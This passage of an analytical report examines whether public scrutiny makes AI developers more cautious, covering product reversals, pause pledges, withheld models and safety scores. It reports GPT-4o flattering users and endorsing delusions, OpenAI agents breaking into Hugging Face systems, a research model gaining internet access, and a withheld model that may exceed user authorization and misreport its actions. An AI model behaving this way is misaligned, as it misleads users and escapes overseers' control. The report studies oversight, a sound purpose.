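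In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found that some of Google's AI summaries gave false and misleading health information. Experts called one, about liver function tests, "dangerous" (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). Google removed summaries only for certain search phrases that the newspaper had flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* noted that slightly different wording could still produce a summary.

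In 2024, Google said it did not "fix" searches one by one, and it tightened its rules for health summaries. In 2026, a spokesperson said the company did not comment on individual removals, so it may also have made broader changes. But the changes outsiders could check covered little more than what the reporters had found.

### Warnings that OpenAI already had

Two of OpenAI's reversals are especially useful evidence because people inside the company had noticed the problem before the public did.

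In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic (too eager to please). VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea, and that users and AI experts complained it even supported delusions and destructive plans. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision to release a sycophantic update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made the problem worse because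 people tend to reward agreeable answers. In this case, the approval of its own users was enough to lead OpenAI to take a risk, even without pressure from a rival.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI had been monitoring the update all weekend and might have reversed it without any bad press. But it had released the update despite private doubts, and it reversed it within days because of its own monitoring and the reaction of a much larger group of users.

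OpenAI promised that problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability could now block a launch, even if users liked the model. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company separately tested its most advanced models for severe hazards, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI therefore responded to the outcry by adding a check for visible harms, and nothing in its account suggests that this took staff or time from the tests for severe ones. Users could confirm for themselves that the old model was back, but people outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether the new rule has ever stopped a launch.

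The other reversal concerned OpenAI's treatment of departing employees. On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that exit contracts forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the contracts existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, had said he gave up his shares to remain free to speak.

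Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause, according to Business Insider. He also wrote that he had not known about the clause. But after Vox published a second story, Business Insider reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and that the language had been standard since 2019. OpenAI then promised to release former employees from their obligation not to criticize it.

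The effect of publicity is easier to see here than in most other episodes. The clause had lasted about five years, including roughly a month after OpenAI's team noticed it, and Altman gave it up within a day of the report. OpenAI may already have been revising its contracts, but the old ones still bound former employees when Vox published. ChatGPT users could not have seen this harm, and a reporter exposed it because she had seen the contract. The change may also matter for severe hazards, since employees are among the few people who could warn the public about them.

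### Grok's pictures in public and in private

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, the chatbot built into his social network, X. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her, and the result would appear in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this kind of abuse used to take more work, because people had to find a suitable tool, make the picture in private and publish it elsewhere.

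Complaints were pouring in by January 3, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that, at the peak, people used Grok to undress others in images thousands of times an hour. Reporters who asked for an explanation at first received only the words "legacy media lies", according to PBS News.

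Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company first limited image editing to paying subscribers. About a week later, on January 14, the company announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal, according to DW.

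Nine Reuters reporters tested the new limits with photos of themselves. Between January 14 and 16, Grok fulfilled 45 of their 55 requests for sexualized images, according to dev.ua. In 17 of those cases, the reporter had told it that the picture would be used to humiliate the person. These requests were private, while Grok's public account was no longer producing as many such pictures, as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted. The improvement was therefore greatest where everyone could see the results. Some of the new limits may not have been fully working on the first day of the test, but in February Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that the problem continued.

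Even Grok's public account still made sexualized pictures of real people without their consent after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and analyzed about 50,000 in which it had made a picture. Using an AI model and human reviewers, they estimated that about 3% contained such pictures. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The researchers could not retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X had removed them, but even if all of those had been abusive, the share would have been below 6%. There is no matching sample from early January, so nobody can calculate how much the restrictions helped.

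Limiting the tool to subscribers was a strange precaution because it may have earned X money. The company said the change would make it easier to hold abusers accountable. Lefkowitz, whose audit of 43 incidents is cited by Fontana and colleagues, concluded that X was charging for the feature without addressing the underlying danger.

xAI cannot have lacked attention, since its owner is one of the most famous people in the world. Yet internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, xAI had made tolerance of offensive material part of what it was selling, and each safeguard made the product less distinctive.

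### How often companies respond at all

Collections of AI incidents are a better source than famous reversals for estimating how often public outcry fails to change what a company does, since the reversals are all cases where the company changed course. However, these collections also depend on press coverage.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The database's editors began marking companies' responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. Of the 163 reports marked as responses, only five showed a company acknowledging an incident on its own initiative. The others quoted a spokesperson answering reporters or officials, or described how victims and legislators had reacted. The five official responses promised improvement without explaining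 what the company would do differently. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic model, published after the researchers had collected their data, was far more specific.

These numbers probably understate how often companies respond, because volunteers may not submit every statement. For example, Richards and colleagues noted that Google's statement about Gemini contained no apology, but Raghavan apologized in a separate post.

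Richards and colleagues found no sign that companies respond more when the public knows whom to blame. Incidents in which the same organization built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. This comparison is somewhat misleading because the incidents with responses include some, mostly deepfakes, in which nobody knew who was responsible and the reports marked as responses described other people's reactions. Most of the difference disappears when those incidents are left out, with shares of about 50% and 46%.

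The database also can't show whether more press coverage leads to a stronger response. One enthusiastic volunteer may submit many articles about the same incident, so Richards and colleagues decided not to measure attention by the number of articles.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a much larger sample of 9,705 entries from three collections, with one news article for each. A language model identified the reported responses and sorted them into categories. It found none in 2,803 entries, or 29%, though some of those articles did not describe an AI incident at all. Among the 6,893 entries that it classified, the results varied by collection:

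| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34% to 45% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system | 20% to 25% |
| Payments or limits on sales | 13% to 16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3% to 4% |

Restrictions and withdrawals make up about 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries. So even among incidents that made the news, most articles did not report that anyone had limited the product. Some incidents involved anonymous scammers, so there may have been no company that could easily respond. The press also tends to cover lawsuits, which inflates the share of legal action, and rarely writes about a company's silence, which makes avoidance look less common than it is. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies did what they had announced.

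### Bad press, lawsuits and regulators

Most of the fastest reversals followed publicity, before any court or regulator had acted. Google paused Gemini's pictures within days, and Altman dropped the exit clause overnight. Law seems to matter more when a company would rather ignore the complaints. Among the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company's own product had harmed its users. In three, officials used existing laws to hold the company accountable. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as issuing a statement or temporarily pausing a feature.

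In an audit of X cited by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images, then reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright infringement, but removed none of the others within three weeks. The images were of the same kind, so the difference probably came from the legal claim.

After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and gave the company 20 days to report its remedies. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it after fixing several of the violations, but maintained that it had complied with the law.

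Grok drew bad press and official pressure at the same time, so the timing of X's changes doesn't show which one prompted them. But according to X's announcement, it blocked some edits everywhere and blocked the generation of revealing pictures only where they were illegal, so at least that part of its response followed the law rather than the outcry.

We can learn less from the lawsuits over suicides. Popchanovska and colleagues report that after one such suit, Character.AI announced it had hired new managers for safety and content policy and more safety engineers. Hiring costs more than issuing a statement, but the company may have hired them before the lawsuit. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers people with personal problems after public criticism. The parents of a teenager also sued OpenAI, but Popchanovska and colleagues list the suit as a separate incident, so it may not have caused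 the change.

### Quick changes and lasting ones

The quickest changes required no new research. OpenAI restored an earlier model, Google stopped generating pictures of people, and Altman gave up a clause that OpenAI said it had never enforced. Repairs took longer. Google needed six months to bring back pictures of people, and it was still correcting its search summaries almost two years after their launch. A fast response may therefore be better evidence that a problem was easy to remove than that the company took it seriously.

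Whether a change lasted seems to depend on who wanted it reversed. Microsoft soon loosened its limits on Bing conversations because users wanted longer ones. OpenAI had no customers pressing it to threaten its former employees again, and those employees would have noticed if it had tried. A restriction that makes a popular product worse needs continued support from outside the company, such as from a regulator or a reporter who repeats the test. The retests of Grok and of Google's health summaries both found that the problems continued after the companies announced changes.

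Google's and OpenAI's promises of stricter reviews could matter more than any of the fixes because they apply to products the public has not seen yet, but they are also the hardest to verify. None of the changes in the table delayed a more capable model, and nearly all of them dealt with failures that users or reporters could already see.

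## Severe hazards, pause pledges and withheld models

Delaying a powerful model is among the most expensive precautions an AI developer can take. Several companies promised to do it if a model became dangerous enough, for example if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Users can't see such a danger in a chatbot's answers, so the public has less to react to than it did when Gemini produced false pictures. In 2025 and 2026, companies weakened their promises, but Anthropic and OpenAI also held back models because of severe hazards. The dates of these decisions give some idea of how much the public influenced them.

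### A promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. In this first version, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

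A pause pledge is an example of what Toner and her co-authors called "tying hands", and breaking it is more embarrassing when more people are watching. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pledge raised its reputational stakes, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning that the company thought the danger was serious.

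But the pledge had an exception from the start. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the pledge to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct them.

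The policy did lead to at least one substantial precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third safety level for some models, which required filters to block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, and it chose to be careful. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters, and it does not mention public outcry in its account.

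That same month, Anthropic also relaxed the standard it was about to meet. On May 14, it changed the third level so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that theft by a few employees would not add much to the risk of biological attacks. This may be right, but because Anthropic both writes the rule and has to follow it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was a correction or a convenient exception.

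### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could do catastrophic damage unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic removed this language in the third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists precautions that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model.

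| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no rival is close | It will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay |
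| A rival with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | It makes no promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes an ordinary race. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. For now, it means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic's July 8, 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a requirement to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and why it decided to go ahead. If an important part of its reasoning is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund welcome these reports but doubt that they can replace a pause as a warning, because acknowledging unacceptable risk in a report that also justifies a release will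 not cause the same alarm.

### Why scrutiny did not protect the pledge

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This pressure came from rivals' abilities rather than their fame, so it isn't an example of the competition effect, although the result was the same.

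When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped that by the time models became much more dangerous, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help coordinate safeguards. By February 2026, almost half of US adults told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. Yet Anthropic found that discussion of safety had gained little traction in the federal government, which had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. AI had become widely known, but this had not produced enough concern about severe hazards for the policy to work as intended.

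Anthropic also argued that no company could put some of the safeguards in place alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable national spy agencies was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

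Government pressure is a weaker explanation. Anthropic rewrote its safety rules during its dispute with the Pentagon, but within days it publicly refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. If it had rewritten the rules to please the government, it would probably have accepted that demand too.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought such promises were worthless. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong.

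Anthropic could have predicted much of this criticism but went ahead anyway, perhaps partly because rewriting a pledge costs less than breaking it. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, breaking a well-known pledge would cost $8 billion in lost trust, and rewriting the pledge beforehand would cost $1 billion. Public attention would then deter the company from breaking the pledge but not from rewriting it. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did say that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

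Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their view is a fair defense of Anthropic's honesty, but it also implies that the company's well-known promise to pause restrained it less than admirers of the promise believed.

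### The other companies' pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to review the companies' policies.

In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. But the reviewers noted that the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

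Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's framework came ten months before Anthropic's new policy, so it cannot have been a response to that change. Google DeepMind and Meta updated their frameworks in April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic. They could have been following its example, or they might have reached the same conclusion separately because they faced the same rivals.

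Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers were prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers' description also makes the change at Anthropic look sharper than it was, since the old pledge already had an exception for careless rivals. Still, all four companies moved in the same direction, and all four are well known. If fame had made pause pledges hard to abandon, at least one of them should have been too embarrassed to do so.

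Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, went further. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, he said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy gives his claim some support, since it allows the company to release a model that poses significant risk if it believes the benefits justify it. But within weeks of his statement, OpenAI slowed work on a model because it could not rule out a danger.

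### Anthropic restricts Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic described a model called Claude Mythos Preview that could find unknown security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them without human help. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of these flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 per attempt. Anthropic restricted access to the model instead of releasing it to the public.

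The restriction came six weeks after the company had dropped its pause pledge, and the policy's thresholds did not require it. Williams and Freund note that the policy's third version removed all references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously monitored as a possible danger. Its best-known safety policy therefore did not cover the hazard behind its best-known act of restraint in 2026, although a separate legal compliance document covered cyberattacks.

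The timing best fits the explanation that Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it found internally. Most of what outsiders knew about the model's abilities came from Anthropic's own tests, so users had little chance to demand a restriction first. Publicity came afterward, when those abilities alarmed leaders in finance, technology and government.

That alarm may have been good for business. Announcing that a product is too powerful for general release effectively advertises its power, and the company can still sell it to selected customers. Anthropic also had reputational reasons for restraint, since an attack on a bank by someone using Claude would hurt its reputation far more than an odd answer would. Nobody outside the company can say how much each consideration mattered, but the restriction did cost Anthropic sales to the general public for a time.

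In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and within days the US government ordered the company to suspend access. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, reports that when officials called about a way around Fable's safeguards, Amodei explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. Anthropic thus had to withdraw Fable against its own judgment, unlike Mythos, which it had chosen to hold back.

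### Companies that would stop if the others did

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also said he would support a pause. OpenAI promised to seek international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop".

The Future of Life Institute emphasized that every one of these endorsements depended on other companies. A pause would begin only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause. This resembles the middle case in Choi and colleagues' model, in which each firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait. Such statements are of some use because rivals learn from them that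 a company may prefer a joint pause to a race. But a company gives up almost nothing by making one as long as nobody can meet the conditions.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more specific request in an open letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not threaten to quit, which would have put more pressure on their employers. OpenAI slowed work on a model ten days later, so the letter could have influenced that decision, but the company's explanation suggests another cause.

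### OpenAI slows down in August

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its testing and slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The evidence came from OpenAI's own preliminary tests of the unreleased model.

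Another event was more visible. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response in unusual detail:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume.
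- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it tested smaller ones.
- It extended its automatic monitoring to all such training, and to all tests involving tools, for models above a certain capability. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

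The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". By the definition of caution used here, these are stronger examples of it than anything companies did after users complained about a chatbot.

The framework seems to have worked in August much as its supporters had hoped. OpenAI found signs of a danger it had named beforehand and did roughly what it had promised. The competitor exception evidently did not stop it. However, the two-week training pause went beyond the framework, and the Hugging Face incident explains that step better. OpenAI did not monitor all of its training runs that used tools until after that incident, in which its agents harmed another company.

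Public attention may have contributed to the slowdown, because the hazard had spread from OpenAI's laboratory to an outside company. Hugging Face is widely used by AI developers and could give its own account of the break-in. But OpenAI says it shut off the riskiest work immediately, which would have left little time for an outcry to prompt that first step. Still, OpenAI gave Axios the news about Astra first, so it evidently cared how the public would see the slowdown.

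### A second pause and a model withheld

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). OpenAI paused work again that month, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

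During that pause, OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was concerned about whether the model stayed within what a user had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI probably based the decision on internal tests, since users had no access to the model. But the timing makes public attention harder to dismiss as an influence than it was for Mythos. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed the decision within a broader industry push to slow the development of more autonomous systems. Altman had just supported a slowdown, and releasing a model with known faults would have made him look insincere. The model's version number also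 suggests a modest revision of an existing model, in which case OpenAI gave up less than it would have by withholding a new generation.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how much depended on the company. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight because OpenAI had made the decision through its own voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more skeptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". OpenAI's pauses are evidence against that as a general rule,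 though they were short.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

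A commercial motive for the timing is hard to rule out, because Anthropic sold shares to the public that month. A law that slowed every developer would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and might keep smaller rivals away. But someone who sincerely believed the argument in Anthropic's February policy, that restraint works only if everyone shares it, would probably make the same proposal as Amodei, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

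### What best explains each decision

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Explanation that best fits the dates | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pause pledge | February 24 | Fear of falling behind capable rivals | Some of the safeguards may have been impossible for one company |
| Anthropic restricted Mythos | April | Its own test results | The restriction also advertised the model |
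| OpenAI slowed work on Astra | August 7 | Its own test results | The Hugging Face incident had already made it more careful |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | By August 18 | An incident that harmed another company | Fear of bad publicity would have pointed the same way |
| Amodei called for a slowdown | September and November | Unclear | Anthropic was about to sell shares |
| OpenAI paused training again | September 20 | An internal incident | The explanation comes from OpenAI |
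| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Its own test results | Industry leaders were publicly urging restraint |

Public attention is not the best explanation for any of these decisions. It could still have influenced them in ways the dates don't show, because a company that fears a scandal may act before anyone outside has noticed a problem. OpenAI might have spent less on containing its models if nobody had heard of the company.

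The kind of danger seems to matter more than the amount of publicity. Developers held models back mainly when they could confirm the danger themselves. Mythos and Astra both raised fears of cyberattacks, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which models reached systems they should not have. Cyber capabilities are easier to measure than most severe hazards, since a tester can count the flaws a model finds and check whether its attacks work. Anthropic's tests for biological danger were much less conclusive. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

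### Openness and the dismissed researchers

For severe hazards, the public depends on what companies and their employees disclose. OpenAI's August statement was much more informative than a typical apology, and in November the company described further controls. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These details give reporters and outside experts something to check later.

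But some incidents from June 2026 became public only in September, so outsiders could not press for changes during the summer. A company also chooses which details to publish, so independent contact with its researchers is more valuable.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

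The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company whose models can carry out cyberattacks has good reason to restrict sensitive information, and employees can break those restrictions with good intentions. Yet even justified dismissals could make other researchers more reluctant to speak to an evaluator. Within days of a news report in 2024, OpenAI gave up its contracts silencing former employees, but current employees who fear for their jobs may stay quiet without any such contract. Scrutiny seems to have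 made OpenAI more willing to publish its own account of its safety work. Outsiders can't tell whether it also made the company less tolerant of employees giving their own accounts, because only the two sides know the relevant facts.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In 2023, many researchers and commentators argued that warnings about human extinction were distracting people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This is plausible because attention and money are limited, but concern about one danger of a technology can also make people more interested in its other dangers.

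The early data mostly count against the claim. An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 estimated how interest in other AI topics changed as interest in extinction risk rose. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much interest normally varies) in searches about extinction risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero, and searches about copyright still grew strongly over the whole period. The analysis is weak evidence either way, because it assumed that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of interest, which is unlikely.

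Donors also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after heavy news coverage of the warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI summit in November fits the claim better, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. However, its organizers argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with other risks.

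Hoes and Gilardi later tested the effect on individuals by showing news headlines to more than 10,000 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The researchers assigned the headlines at random, so this is better evidence than search trends, although reading a few headlines influences people much less than years of news.

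None of these tests covered what happens inside a company, where the same engineers and computers might have to serve both purposes. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought developers' tests for dangerous capabilities were "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". By then, several families had sued AI companies over relatives' suicides. A developer could have neglected those users while preparing for cyberattacks, or it could have spent too little on both. To tell which, researchers would need figures on how many staff and how much computing power a company assigns to each kind of harm, before and after it becomes worried about a catastrophe.

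## Whether better-known companies score higher on safety

No AI developer publishes figures like those, so anyone comparing companies has to rely on outside scorecards. If fame makes companies careful, the best-known developers should score well on these.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders can examine them before release. The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and news reports, and five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven reviewers then gave letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

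The institute converts the reviewers' grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averages the grades in each area, then averages the six areas. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, which is only a C+. Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, and not all of them grade every area, so a different panel could give the same company a different score.

The Future of Life Institute says in its summary of the index that it wants to counterbalance competition by "creating reputational pressure". The index is therefore meant to produce the scrutiny effect as well as to measure safety. Newspapers including The New York Times and the Financial Times have covered it.

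The scores are an imperfect measure of caution. No indicator specifically measures how long a company delayed a model, and the evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's pauses in August and September. Many indicators give companies credit for publishing something. One gives credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company that said little in public would therefore score badly.

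### One company decides the answer

The table shows the scores beside two measures of how well known the companies are. The first is the share of US adults who ever use each chatbot, from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), which is based on its February survey. The second is the share of registered voters who had heard of each company, from a March survey by researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

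| Company and chatbot | Adults who use the chatbot | Voters who have heard of the company | Safety score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 44% | 74% | 2.28 |
| Google (Gemini) | 24% | 96% | 2.01 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 14% | At least 92% | 1.32 |
| xAI (Grok) | 8% | 15% | 0.65 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6% | 47% | 2.66 |
| DeepSeek | No figure | 42% | 0.47 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put the companies in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. To calculate it, rank the companies on both measures and find the difference d between each company's two ranks. For n companies without ties, the correlation is

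1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI rank first to fourth by use and second to fifth by safety, so the difference between the two ranks, d, is 1 for each company. Anthropic ranks fifth by use and first by safety, so its d is 4. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 20, and the rank correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Among these five companies, having more users is not associated with a higher or lower safety score.

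Without Anthropic, the other four companies rank in the same order on both measures, and the correlation is 1. Leaving out any other company instead gives a correlation of −0.2. The same data can therefore support the claim that popular developers are safer or the claim that popularity makes no difference, depending on whether Anthropic is included.

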